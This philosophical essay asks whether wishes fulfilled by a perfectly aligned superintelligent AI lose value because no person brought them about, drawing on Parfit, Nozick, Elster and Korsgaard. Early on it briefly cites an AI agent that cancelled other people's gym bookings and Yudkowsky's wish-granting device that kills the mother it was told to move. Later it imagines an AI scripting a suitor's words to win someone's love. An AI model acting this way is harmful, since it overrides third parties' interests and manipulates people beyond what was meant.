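# Do wishes lose their meaning when a superintelligent AI grants them?

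## The question, the argument and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual and practical task. Most writing about such systems concerns the danger that they might pursue their own goals or follow instructions in ways nobody wanted. Some philosophers instead suppose that the engineering goes well, and the AI understands what people wish for and reliably brings it about. One criticism is that the results would still lack something important, even when they are exactly what people wanted, because the agency behind them is not human. This criticism has no settled name in the literature, so this report uses the label "hollow-core critique".

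The setting is hypothetical. *On visions of a good future for humanity* describes an AI that makes and carries out plans better than entire firms and societies, and could therefore take control of every key decision about civilisation and each person's fate. People disagree about whether anything like it is close, and *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) doubts that a system able to resolve major human problems is near. The hollow-core critique does not depend on whether anyone ever builds such an AI, because imagining perfect help is a way to find out what people value in their own efforts. "Wish-granting AI" will mean a superintelligence that is assumed to understand wishes correctly and fulfil them safely.

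### Wishes that come out right

The stipulation removes the oldest worry about granted wishes, that they come out wrong. Midas turned his bread, wine and daughter to gold, and Tithonus received immortality without youth. In their September 2026 essay *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan compare both stories to an AI agent that got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is a much-cited analysis of that drift. In it, someone in a wheelchair, whose mother is inside a burning building, owns an Outcome Pump, a device that makes any outcome its user can specify more probable. The user asks for the mother to be far from the centre of the building, and the gas main explodes and throws her body clear.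 A rule against explosions does not help, because she may then fall from a window and break her neck. Every added rule leaves other bad outcomes possible, and Yudkowsky concludes that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe. In a May 2024 note he added that his point was how complex human values are, and so how much a superintelligence would have to be made to want. He denied ever having meant that it could not understand them.

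*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* also describes the genie that matters for the hollow-core critique. This genie shares all the wisher's standards of judgement, so the wisher could say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", or say nothing at all. It cares about how a wish is granted as well as the result, and would rather have a firefighter lead the mother out than have a purple monster seize her and leave her traumatised. Yet Yudkowsky's long list of things the wisher might care about, from the mother's state of mind to the life of the family dog, leaves out having carried her out oneself, and the hollow-core critique is about that omission.

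Popular discussion often mixes the two worries. Within a few lines of *The bittersweet desire for intelligence*, Kim discusses both an AI that abolishes tedious meetings by abolishing the company and the question of what purpose remains for humans if machines solve everything. Better engineering would keep the AI from abolishing the company, but it would not answer the question about purpose and might make it more pressing.

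Three wishes will serve as tests: that a sick child recover, that I prove a theorem, and that a certain person love me.

The wish about the child is an outcome wish, a wish that something be the case however it comes about. A parent has no cause for complaint if the cure came from a surgeon, a new drug or luck. The wish about the theorem is agency-conditioned, a wish that something come about through a particular person's own doing. A mathematician who wants the theorem settled and one who wants to settle it herself may use nearly the same words, but if an AI produces a proof overnight, only the first gets what she wanted. Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* draws a similar distinction for science as a whole, between producing useful solutions and pursuing understanding. The wish for love involves another person, and most people who wish for it want the affection to be that person's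 own, so an AI that installed the affection would have delivered something else.

### The argument

The hollow-core critique can take the form of a short argument.

1. When a wish-granting AI fulfils a wish, the AI brings the outcome about and no person does.
2. Part of what makes the outcome worth wanting depends on a person's bringing it about.
3. So the granted outcome lacks part of what made it worth wanting.

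The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it is weaker than the word "hollow" suggests. It is only that part of a wish's meaning is lost, and that part may be tiny or, for the sick child, nothing. Even where the loss is real, the gain may be much larger. Few parents would leave a child ill for another week so that a human doctor could have the credit.

One could also argue that a person does bring the outcome about, since the AI acted on the wisher's wish. People who commission a house often say that they built it, and they are not simply lying. How much of the outcome can be attributed to the wish depends on how the wisher's choice is connected to the result.

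The stipulation that the AI understands wishes correctly creates a different difficulty. If the mathematician wishes to prove the theorem herself, an AI that understands this will teach her or leave her alone rather than give her a finished proof. The conditional-wish problem is that some wishes include a condition on how they come true, and the better the AI understands such a wish, the less it may do to grant it. A critic who pictures the AI proving the theorem anyway is describing a wish granted wrongly, which the stipulation rules out.

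The rest of the argument depends on the claim that part of an outcome's worth comes from who brought it about. This claim relies on the idea of final value, the value something has for its own sake and not for what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the idea through a chain of questions. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be met, and we can then ask why that is good. At some point the answers reach something that is good in itself, from which the earlier items drew their value. Human effort usually comes early in such chains. If it had value only as a means, a better means could replace it without loss. The critique therefore works only if effort, or the fact that an outcome came from effort, matters for its own sake.

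An old objection to this draws on G. E. Moore, who held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties, so that two things exactly alike must be equally valuable. If final value were always intrinsic in this sense, a proof written by an AI would have the same final value as an identical proof written by a mathematician, and their origins could matter only for their effects. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, argue that final value need not be intrinsic. People may value an original painting for its own sake because it is the original, which is a fact about its relation to the painter. Their other example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. A sceptic can reply that the dress is only a means to feeling connected with her. They answer that a desire for connection may explain how people came to value the dress without making it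 merely a means. Their argument answers the objection by showing that final value can rest on a thing's history, but it leaves open whether "a person did this" is the kind of historical fact that matters for theorems, cures or anything else.

### Four complaints behind the word "hollow"

A critic who calls the granted outcome hollow may mean any of four things, and each can be true when the others are false.

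The critic may mean that the wish did not come true. The mathematician wished to prove the theorem, and she did not prove it. This complaint is about how accurately the AI granted the wish, and it no longer applies if she only wanted somebody to settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a close parallel, in which a person wants to write a great novel and her desire stays unfulfilled if she only hallucinates writing it. A wish-granting AI could produce a real novel, in print and with her name on the cover, and she would still not have written it.

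A wish can also come true without the result being one's own. Someone who wanted a fortune and inherits one has what he wanted, but he knows he did not make it. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom Tubali interviewed in *The hidden cost of letting AI make your life easier*, connects achievement with long projects, the slow growth of skill, and peers who recognise each other's work. He thinks AI threatens meaning if it takes over the meaningful activities and leaves people the meaningless ones, but that it is not inherently good or bad for meaning. The loss therefore depends on which tasks the AI takes over. Most of the complaint would not apply to an AI that cured diseases but left theorems for people to prove.

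The objection that granted wishes leave people with the wrong feelings can mean two different things. The mathematician may feel no joy when she reads the AI's proof, or the AI may make her feel proud of something she didn't do. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it matches its object, as pride matches something one has done, so her pride would not be fitting. The parent of the sick child need not have either problem, because relief fits the recovery no matter who caused it.

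The last complaint is about who is in charge, and it could remain even if all the other problems were fixed. An AI might leave mathematicians to prove their own theorems but be able to stop them whenever it judged best. Their wishes would come true, and their pride would be warranted because the proofs were their own, but the AI would still be in charge. *The Solved World* argues that a system which produces only outcomes we would endorse may still relate to us in a way that is incompatible with freedom. Perry (2023), in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, objects that dreams of aligned AI give up too much agency to the machine. Among AI safety researchers, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) make the charge in the title of their paper, *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. Metz (2020), in *Life, meaning of*, reports a version from the philosophy of religion, the suggestion that God's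 existence might undercut the kind of independence that real meaning requires. The complaint therefore applies to any carer who is perfectly good and vastly stronger than everyone else, whether or not that carer is artificial.

### Well-being and meaning

Whether these complaints describe a loss to the person depends on what well-being is, meaning what makes a life go well for the person living it. Theories of well-being are usually divided into three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces this division to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) but argues for a different one. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on building AI that helps people flourish, declines to choose among theories of the good life and treats their elements as interacting. That may be sensible for engineers, but it does not settle the dispute over wishes, because the theories disagree about which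 complaints count as losses.

Hedonism holds that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. If so, only the complaint about feeling can identify a loss, and only where pleasure is missing, since unearned pride is as pleasant as any other. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked, though none of the events in them would take place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being warns against rejecting hedonism on that basis alone. It suggests hedonists could reply that people get more pleasure from activities they believe matter in themselves, so the belief may be useful even if it is false. By the same reasoning, a critic of granted wishes who believes that one's own effort matters for its own sake could be relying on a habit of mind that was useful while effort was necessary.

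Desire theories identify well-being with getting what one wants, so they seem to endorse wish-granting. They also face an objection that does not involve AI. Parfit imagined an addictive drug that is free, always available and gives no pleasure, but creates a strong craving for it every morning. Taking it would satisfy thousands of strong desires, but hardly anyone thinks this would improve a life. Desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or to the desires one would have if fully informed. The case shows that a fulfilled wish can be empty for reasons unrelated to who fulfilled it, and that kind of emptiness does not support the hollow-core critique. On a desire theory, the remaining complaints matter only to the extent that people care about them. Having the work done for her is a loss for the mathematician if she wants to do it herself, but not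 otherwise.

Objective-list theories hold that some things besides pleasure and the satisfaction of desire are good for a person, typically including knowledge and friendship. These theories are the most useful to the critic. Some philosophers include autonomy, understood as living one's own life for oneself in an informed and reflective way, and others might add achievement. But the list can only be drawn up by reflective judgement, which is true of every theory of well-being, according to the encyclopedia's entry. A critic who puts "doing it oneself" on the list and then observes that the AI takes it away has assumed the disputed premise. The critic still has to justify including it by showing that it explains cases that pleasure and desire cannot.

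The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007) reports that most philosophers treat meaning in a life as a final value, something worth having for its own sake, which comes in degrees and differs from both happiness and moral rightness. A life can gain meaning after the person dies, as Van Gogh's arguably did when the world came to appreciate his paintings. People can also gain meaning by sacrificing their own well-being for others. A minority of philosophers instead reduce meaning to an objective kind of well-being. *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life*, a review of one leading account, identifies one difference between meaning and pleasure, which is that meaning focuses on action and pleasure on sensation. The latest revision of the encyclopedia entry lists Nick Bostrom's 2024 work on a hypothetical superintelligence among studies of particular cases.

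The difference matters most for the wish that looked safest, curing a sick child. An AI's cure leaves the child as well off as a doctor's would. But one of the encyclopedia's examples of an action that carries meaning in itself is rescuing a child from a burning building, and if an AI always arrives first, no person will do that again. The children are no worse off, but would-be rescuers may lose a way for their lives to matter, and it is awkward to regret that when the children are safe.

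## Wishes that say how they must come true

The regret about rescuers is less awkward when we consider what a would-be rescuer wants. Hardly anyone who hopes to be brave in a fire hopes for the fire. People want to save a child if the child is in danger and nobody else is there to help, so if an AI always arrives first, that wish never applies. The mathematician who wishes to prove a theorem seems worse off, because she was afraid that someone else would prove it first. Much of the hollow-core critique depends on this difference in how the two wishes are structured.

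### The forms a wish can take

Philosophers usually treat a desire as a relation between a person and a proposition, a claim that can be true or false. *Desire and Satisfaction* (Shaw, 2020) calls this the standard view. On this view, a desire is satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated if it is not, so whether an outcome satisfies a wish depends on which proposition the person has in mind.

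The parent wants the child to recover. That wish mentions no one but the child, so an AI that brings about the recovery satisfies it. The mathematician wants to produce a proof herself. If she does, a proof will exist, but a proof can also exist without her having had any part in it. An AI that produces the proof makes it true that a proof exists, which follows from what she wanted, but it doesn't fulfill her wish.

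Other wishes have the form "if C, then p". Suppose a mathematician wants there to be a proof by spring if she is still working on the problem then. In elementary logic, an if-then claim is true whenever its first half is false. If her wish were only that such a claim be true, an AI could satisfy it by getting her to drop the problem in February. Reading the wish as "C and p" is no better, because dropping the problem would then frustrate it. Neither result seems right, because if she moves on to other work, her wish is neither satisfied nor frustrated.

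Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley proposed a solution in their article "Desires" (2008). As the blog post *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) explains, they treat desire as a relation between a person and two propositions, the object of the desire and the condition under which it applies. For an ordinary desire, the condition always holds. If the condition of a conditional desire fails, the desire is cancelled rather than satisfied or frustrated. The post gives the example of a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. Santa will not have one, but it would be odd to say that the world has thwarted the child's desire.

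The following table applies these forms to an AI that produces p by itself.

| Form of the wish | Example | Effect of the AI's producing p |
|---|---|---|
| That p | That the sick child recover | Satisfies the wish |
| That I bring p about | That I prove the theorem | Does not satisfy the wish, and frustrates it if the person's own chance has gone |
| That p, on condition C | That there be a proof by spring, if I am still working on the problem | Satisfies the wish if C holds; if C fails, the wish lapses whatever the AI does |
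| That I bring p about, on condition that nobody else does | That I save the child, if nobody else is there to do it | Cancels the wish |

The last row combines an agency-conditioned wish with a conditional desire. It is easy to confuse with a plain wish to do the thing oneself, because in both cases the AI gets there first. But a rescuer who finds the child already safe has nothing to regret, while a mathematician who finds her theorem in a journal usually feels beaten. If she doesn't mind and picks another open problem, she probably wanted to prove something that nobody had proved, and this theorem was only a candidate. A critic who wants to show that an AI deprives people of what they wanted needs examples of frustrated wishes, not cancelled ones.

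A firefighter might also want there to be people for him to rescue. An AI that always arrived first would frustrate that wish, though most people would think worse of him for having it. Even when a rescuer's wish is cancelled, his life may have less meaning without the rescue if meaning does not depend on what he wants.

### Desires that lapse and desires that last

The idea that a desire can lapse is older than McDaniel and Bradley's article. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) observed that some desires are implicitly conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want to do so only if he still feels like it then. Parfit thought this natural for many desires whose fulfilment we expect to enjoy, since we will not enjoy it once the desire has gone. Other desires lack this condition. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train, hearing about her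 ambitions and coming to want her to succeed, while knowing that he will never see her again and that the feeling will fade. He wants her to succeed whether or not he still remembers her when she does.

His longest example contrasts an outcome wish with an agency-conditioned wish. For fifty years a man works to save Venice and pays into a preservation fund. His two strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours. If a wish-granting AI secured the city overnight, before anything he had done had helped, it would satisfy the outcome wish and frustrate the other. If he had to choose, he would presumably rather have Venice safe than help save it, and we would find the reverse preference strange. Such mixed wishes are probably common. They would explain how someone could be both grateful for an AI's help and disappointed by it without being confused.

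Parfit then supposes that the man takes up a new passion and stops caring about Venice. His old desires were not conditional on his continuing to have them, because at the time he would have said that he wanted the city saved even if he later lost interest. A theory that gives equal weight to every desire in a person's life may imply that he still has a reason to pay, which Parfit thinks is embarrassing for the theory. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper doubts Parfit's case for the opposite view, that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. A wish-granting AI with a record of someone's lifetime of wishes would have to act on one view or the other. If it saved Venice after the man had stopped caring, the result might well feel hollow to him, but it would feel just as hollow if human engineers had saved the city.

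Shaw disputes the need for a category of cancelled desires. In Shaw's reconstruction, McDaniel and Bradley's argument concerns Tom, who wants to eat, loses the desire, and then eats anyway so as not to offend his host. On the standard view, his earlier desire is satisfied because he ate, and it would have been frustrated if he had gone to bed without eating. McDaniel and Bradley find both verdicts plainly wrong. Shaw replies that "satisfied" can mean either that what Tom wanted came true or that his desire ended in the normal way, as hunger ends through eating. When Tom eats out of politeness, what he wanted does come true, but his desire cannot end normally because it has already ended. Separating the two meanings removes the contradiction and, Shaw thinks, a main reason for giving every desire a second proposition.

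If only the AI proves the theorem, "I prove the theorem" is false, so the wish is unfulfilled on either view. The dispute matters more for wishes like the rescuer's, but even there the standard view doesn't have to imply a loss. If the rescuer wants it to be true that he acts whenever a child is in danger and nobody else is there, a night when an AI handles every fire does not make that false.

Shaw develops the second meaning for appetites, where biology gives us some idea of how a desire normally ends. An insatiable desire to eat can have a true content, since the person is eating, and still not end. The critic might also argue that a mathematician who wanted only that there be a proof could read the AI's and be as restless as before. But it is much less clear how curiosity about a theorem normally ends, and for many people, reading a good proof is enough to end it.

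An AI also could not grant a wish by removing it. Shaw points out that a pill that erases hunger does not satisfy the desire to eat, and repeats a joke Wittgenstein made against Bertrand Russell. If the object of a desire were whatever ended it, a man who wanted an apple but lost his appetite when someone punched him in the stomach would have wanted the punch. An AI that made the mathematician stop caring about theorems would leave her with no thwarted wish, at least if her wish applied only for as long as she had it, but it would not have given her anything she wished for.

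### What the AI can do about the theorem

Suppose the mathematician tells the AI that she wishes to prove a particular theorem. The AI can prove it for her, help with part of the proof, make her a better mathematician or leave her alone.

If the AI proves the theorem in her place, her wish to prove it does not come true. A more powerful AI might produce the proof sooner, but it could not fulfil her wish this way, because she would have to have proved the theorem without proving it. Planting a false memory would not help either, just as hallucinating a novel does not amount to writing one. Parfit notes that hedonists have to say that a lifelong false belief in having solved a scientific problem would be as good for a person as solving it. But even hedonists need not say that the person's wish came true.

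If someone wishes to prove a theorem herself, logic rules out only the AI's proving it instead of her. The AI could still get her to prove it, as teachers do with students every day. Even if the AI had already proved the theorem, she could prove it for herself without reading the AI's proof, just as students still prove Pythagoras' theorem. But she could no longer be the first to prove it, if that was what she wanted.

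Partial help is harder to judge. Mathematicians use libraries, colleagues and computer algebra, and still say that they proved their results. Parfit's man wanted to be one of the saviours of Venice, which leaves room for others, and a mathematician with a similar wish loses nothing if the AI checks her lemmas. One who wants to do it entirely alone loses her wish with the first useful hint. Most people are probably somewhere in between. If the AI supplies the decisive idea and leaves her the routine steps, she could truthfully call herself a co-author and still feel that this was not what she had wished for. Perfect understanding might not settle the matter, because she may never have decided how much help was too much. (Whether the result still depends on her choices is a separate matter from whether she gets what she wished for.)

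The AI could instead make her better able to prove the theorem herself, perhaps by teaching her the neighbouring fields, curing her migraines or giving her ten more years of good health. If she then proved it, her wish would come true in full. But the AI has to leave the proving to her, and putting the finished argument into her memory would be doing it for her. She may also wish to be first. The more closely the AI fits its coaching to the theorem, the less likely that is, because an AI that knows which exercises will lead her to this proof has very likely worked it out already. A good general education would not have that drawback.

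If the AI holds back, the wish may fail. Someone who wishes to prove a theorem herself may die with half a proof. An AI could guarantee that the theorem gets proved, but to guarantee that she proves it, the AI would have to be ready to step in whenever she got stuck, and at some point that becomes doing it for her. For wishes like hers, the AI can greatly raise the odds of success but perhaps cannot guarantee it. Other people may also lose out if the AI holds back. A colleague who needs the result for his own work wants only that there be a proof, and if she wants to be first, the AI cannot give him one right away without denying her wish.

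A human rival who proved the theorem would frustrate her wish just as the AI would. She objects that the agency behind the proof was not her own, which differs from the hollow-core critique's objection that the agency behind granted wishes is not human. Someone might instead wish for human beings, whoever they are, to settle the great open problems. The AI would frustrate that wish but the rival would not, and a person who had only that wish ought to be delighted by the rival's success.

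### Why nobody can order love

The wish that a certain person love me also comes with a condition, though this one has little to do with effort. Suppose a shy man wishes his neighbour loved him. He wants her affection to be her own response to what he is like, so affection installed in her would not satisfy his wish. The condition limits how her feeling can come about, but it does not require her to do anything, since people rarely decide to love someone.

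The social theorist Jon Elster described a related obstacle. His *States that are Essentially by-products*, which is also the title of a chapter in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983), identifies psychological and social states that come about only as by-products of actions taken for other ends. Trying to produce such a state prevents it. Many of these states are desirable, so people keep trying anyway, which Elster calls "excess of will". The publisher's summary of the chapter, *States that are essentially by-products* (2016), gives the example of spontaneity, which people prevent by trying for it. The chapter also covers attempts to produce such states in other people, by commanding them or by behaving in ways meant to impress them. If the neighbour notices how hard the man is working to be charming, she will probably be less charmed.

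The summary mentions an objection that Elster himself considers important, which is that some technology might bring about states such as spontaneity indirectly. A wish-granting AI would be an extremely powerful technology of this kind. A person spoils his own spontaneity by trying to be spontaneous, but an AI could do the trying for him. It could arrange an evening so absorbing that he forgets himself, and not tell him why it suggested going. Elster's claim that nobody can bring such states about intentionally looks too strong for this case. The case is also awkward for the hollow-core critique, which treats a person's own agency as part of what makes outcomes worth having, because here the AI succeeds by removing the person's own effort.

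Love is harder, because hiding the AI's part might make matters worse. The AI could seat the two neighbours next to each other at a dinner, as friends sometimes do. If she came to love him, it would be because of him, and the condition would hold. But if the AI fed him every remark through an earpiece, knowing which words would move her, she would be responding to the AI's script. Elster discusses a similar trick, in which people fake the unselfconscious behaviour that would have had the desired effect. The AI intends the same result in both cases, so the difference is whether her affection is a response to him. A critic might still object to the dinner if the AI could predict its outcome with certainty, but that objection is to the AI's power over her and would apply however genuine her feelings were.

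Elster also describes the intellectual mistake of explaining one of these states by an action designed to bring it about. He thinks the state's presence is usually a sign that no one took such an action. If an AI quietly granted wishes, the explanation would no longer be a mistake, and happily married people could reasonably wonder whether someone had wished for their marriage. The shy man could ask the AI, though he might prefer not to.

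The love wish therefore supports only part of the critic's argument. It shows that the cause of an outcome can be part of what someone wants, but not that the cause has to be effort, since love is no worse when nobody worked for it.

### Wishing and choosing

Aristotle gives a reason to think that not every wish carries a hidden "through me", though it would help the critic if every wish did. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that people can wish for things their own efforts could never bring about, such as immortality or a particular athlete's victory, but choose only what they think they can bring about themselves. Wish is directed more at ends and choice at means, so we wish to be healthy and choose the acts that will make us healthy. In the next chapter, Aristotle defines choice as a deliberate desire for things in our own power. By this account, choosing involves one's own agency,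 but a person can wish for something without having any role in bringing it about. Many wishes, including the parent's, are like that.

In Aristotle's example of the athlete, a spectator who wishes for a certain runner to win has no part in the race, but the runner does. If an AI slowed the other competitors or moved the finishing line, the spectator would not get what she wished for, because finishing first that way is not winning a race. So a wish can leave out the wisher's agency and still include someone else's, as the wish for love includes the neighbour's own response. The wish for health includes no one's agency. Aristotle's examples count against a condition on how all wishes must come true, but they leave open whether a particular wish has one.

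Even on a modern theory that ties desire to action, people can want something without wanting to be the one who gets it. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which people desire something when they are inclined to do whatever would help to produce it if their beliefs were true. A thirsty person is disposed to fetch water, but she is happy if someone hands her a glass. The disposition explains what she will do if nobody helps, and "by me" is no part of what she wants. The definition may also be too narrow. *Whimsical Desires* argues that people can have genuine desires with no disposition to act on them, and if it is right, the link between desire and readiness to act is looser than Stalnaker supposed.

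In practice, a wish-granting AI would blur Aristotle's distinction between wishing and choosing. People can choose to ask, so if asking reliably produced health, long life and a proof of the theorem, they could choose many things they could once only wish for, though asking would be the only means left to choose.

### Conditions invented afterwards

A sceptic may suspect that people make these conditions up afterwards. On this view, the mathematician asked for a proof, felt flat when she received it, and only then said that she had meant to find it herself. *Theorizing about desire* (2008), another blog post, reports a similar suggestion from the philosopher Liz Harman, who proposes that many desires that look conditional are unconditional desires that people have not thought through. A child who wants to be a fireman when he grows up, for example, takes it for granted that he will still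 want to be one then. The post replies that treating the desire as conditional explains why the grown man is no worse off for having become something else, and asks how Harman's account would explain this. The reply works well for the fireman, because almost everyone agrees that he has lost nothing, but it is less useful for the theorem, because people disagree about whether the mathematician has lost anything.

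It is better to ask whether a wish is conditional before it is granted. Parfit's man could ask himself whether he would want Venice saved even if he stopped caring. The mathematician can ask herself whether she would want the AI to send her a complete proof tonight. If she says yes at once, she had an outcome wish, and any complaint she makes tomorrow is new. If she says no, that is some reason to think the condition was there already.

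One answer does not prove much. Someone who has dreamed of climbing a mountain may accept a helicopter ride for the view, even though the ride is not what he dreamed of. The mathematician may refuse the AI's proof because she expects it to be unreadable, or because she hopes to win a prize. Changing the offer helps to separate these motives. If she lets the AI secretly publish the proof under her name, she wanted the credit. If she is content to have the AI explain the proof until she understands every line, she wanted to understand it. If she turns down both offers, she seems to have wanted to find the proof herself.

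The questions can still mislead. She may have come to want the theorem settled for its own sake only because she expected to settle it herself, and she may lose interest once that expectation is gone. In that case the expectation caused her wish but was not part of what she wished for, so the AI satisfied the wish, even if she stopped caring soon after she heard the news. We could not tell from her disappointment alone whether this had happened or whether she had wanted to settle the theorem herself, which is one more reason to distrust what people report afterwards.

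At least some wishes came with conditions on how they must come true long before AI could grant them. Crossword books often print the solutions at the back, but solvers who could copy them out in a minute do not look, because they want to solve the puzzle themselves. Parents of a sick child, by contrast, do not hesitate over an easy cure. The sceptic is right that a person can add a condition in hindsight, but wrong if he thinks every condition is added that way.

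### When the value has the condition

The conditions discussed so far are part of what people want, but conditions could also be part of what makes a thing good. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, separates two contrasts. One is between things we value for their own sake and things we value as means. The other is between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from some other source. According to Langton (2007), Korsgaard thinks moral philosophy became confused by failing to keep these contrasts apart. If we keep them apart, we can say that a thing's goodness depends on its being pleasant without concluding that it is merely a means to pleasure. One of Korsgaard's examples is a mink coat, which someone might want for its own sake even though nobody would care about coats if people did not feel the cold.

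Final value can therefore be conditional. Thomas Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) mentions the view that pleasure has value only if the person who feels it is virtuous. On that view, a cruel man's pleasure is worth nothing, however intense it is and however much he wants it. Philosophers who share Moore's idea of intrinsic value would have to place the goodness elsewhere, perhaps in the combination of pleasure and virtue, but the cruel man's pleasure would still be worth nothing. A critic of wish-granting could similarly claim that a proof is worth having for its own sake, but only if a person worked it out.

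The same condition has different effects in a desire and in a value. A desire lapses when its condition fails, so the person has not missed anything she wanted. But if a thing's value is conditional and the condition fails, she may still want the thing and get it, and it may be worth less than she believed. Only conditional value fits the hollow-core critique, which is about outcomes that are exactly what people wanted. A finished proof from the AI is not such an outcome if "by me" is part of the mathematician's wish. If she wanted only that there be a proof, she has what she wanted, and the critic has to argue that it is worth less than she thinks.

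Korsgaard's distinction allows for that argument but does not establish it. She focuses on Kant's view that some things are good as ends because people take an interest in them. An AI's proof meets this condition as soon as a mathematician cares about it, and an AI's cure meets it as soon as a parent does. To show that such proofs and cures are hollow, the critic needs a further condition, that a human brought them about, and a reason to believe that their value depends on that condition.

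## Nozick's result machine and the value of where an outcome comes from

One way to look for such a reason is to imagine a case in which the outcome stays the same and only who brings it about changes. Nozick (1974) describes three machines in *The Experience Machine*, a passage from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. The first is famous, but the third, which he describes in a single sentence, provides such a case.

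### Three machines

In the experience machine, people float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains and believe they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they come out briefly to choose their next two years of experiences from a large library. Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug in, for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. Finally, the machine confines us to a world that people have made, with no contact with anything deeper.

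The transformation machine makes its user the sort of person she would like to be, as brave or witty as she wishes, so long as she is still herself. Nozick is sure that nobody would use it to become that person and then climb into the experience machine's tank. The experience machine could be limited to experiences that someone like her could have, so the reason cannot be that life in the tank would have nothing to do with her character. He concludes that something matters to us besides our experiences and what we are like.

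Perhaps we also want to make a difference in the world. The result machine produces any result its user would have produced, including her share of joint projects. The man in Parfit's example who wants to save Venice could stay at home, and the preservation fund would be as large as if he had worked.

This makes the result machine the closest precedent for a wish-granting AI. A mathematician who uses one need not be wrong about anything, whereas one in the tank is wrong about whether her proof exists. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick asks whether we would want our children to have a happy life that depended on deceptions, with critics who only pretended to admire their work and partners who were secretly unfaithful. The result machine involves no deception, so any remaining objection to it must rest on something else.

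The result machine produces only what its user would have produced anyway, but the AI could also produce things the user never could. If the mathematician would have proved her theorem in ten years, the machine saves her that work. The machine would do nothing for a parent who has no means of curing a sick child, whereas the AI would cure the child. People who refuse the machine only have to do the work themselves, but a parent who refuses the AI could lose the child. So we can't assume that people who would turn down the machine would also turn down the AI.

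### Living our lives for us

Nozick is most disturbed by the machines' "living of our lives for us". He suggests that perhaps we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality, which no machine can do for us. He doesn't elaborate beyond saying that he believes the point is connected with free will and causal accounts of knowledge. His brevity is easier to understand given that he was discussing how people may treat animals, and needed only to show that felt experience might not be all that matters.

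Nozick says that we would refuse the experience machine, whether used alone or after the transformation machine, but he doesn't say that we would refuse the result machine. Agheli (2020), in *An Intentionalist Refutation of the "Experience Machine" Debate*, misreads him as claiming that most people would refuse all three. Many people would presumably use a result machine for some things. Someone who let it do her tax return and clear her gutters would still be living her own life.

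Nozick's diagnosis fits a person who lets the machine do everything. She would have many results but hardly any activities, and we could fairly say that the machine had lived her life for her. But this does not make each result worth less, just as a nap is not a waste merely because sleeping through a whole life would be. The hollow-core critique is about each granted wish, so it needs an argument that Nozick does not provide.

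Nozick writes in *The Examined Life* that we want particular kinds of contact with reality, including exploring it, responding to it, altering it and creating something new ourselves. The owner of a result machine can explore and respond as much as anyone, for example by reading the proof or visiting the rescued city. She loses only the chance to alter and create things herself, and only where she uses the machine.

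Thaddeus Metz later used the result machine to argue against the consequentialist view that a life is more meaningful the more good it produces. Wells (2015) reports in *Meaning in Consequences* that Metz compares bringing about a good result at the push of a button with bringing it about through hard work. He also compares someone who gives inherited money to a poor community with someone who works to benefit it. In both pairs, Metz judges that the work gives a life more meaning, other things being equal. If he is right, good results are not the only source of meaning. Bramble (2015), in *Consequentialism about Meaning in Life*, defends the rival view that a person's life as a whole was meaningful if and only if it made the world better in some way, so pushing the button could be enough.

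### What the theories of well-being imply

Hedonists should ask only how life with the result machine feels. For them, its owner loses something only if she enjoys herself less than she would have done by working, for example because she gets bored.

Hedonists can say this and still admit that people want to do things themselves. Kawall (1999), in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Wellbeing*, defends the wider family of theories that say only a person's mental states affect her well-being. Kawall's stamp collector treasures the stamps themselves, but the hobby may benefit him only through the pleasure, patience and goals it gives him. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade cares more about his comrades than about his own well-being. Someone who refuses the result machine likewise shows that she values doing things herself, but doing them may not make her better off.

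Hedonists can also try to explain the reluctance away. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, describes Roger Crisp's suggestion that early humans who thought accomplishment mattered in itself made better hunters, and that others rewarded them with food and status. If so, our distrust of unearned results may be left over from the Stone Age. Bramble replies that Crisp still has to explain how caring about one's own accomplishments leads to the belief that accomplishment is good for people in general. Crisp also has to say which beliefs about well-being don't have a similar origin. Otherwise, his explanation could undermine the belief that pleasure is good as easily as the belief that effort is.

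For desire theorists, the verdict on the result machine depends on whether its owner wanted to do the thing herself or only wanted it done. Philosophers have usually thought that desire theories have no trouble with the experience machine, because most people want real friends and real accomplishments, which the machine does not give them. Bramble doubts this, because some people say they would happily plug in, and we tend to think they are making a mistake that better knowledge of their own preferences would not correct. Nozick, too, says that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it. Bramble therefore suggests treating the experience machine as an objection to both hedonism and desire theories.

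His point applies less clearly to the result machine. Suppose a man wants a beautiful garden but has no interest in gardening. The machine gives him the garden, and he sits in it every evening with friends. It would be odd to insist that he is making a mistake. More people would think he was if he felt the same way about everything he might have done, but their worry would then be about his whole life rather than the garden.

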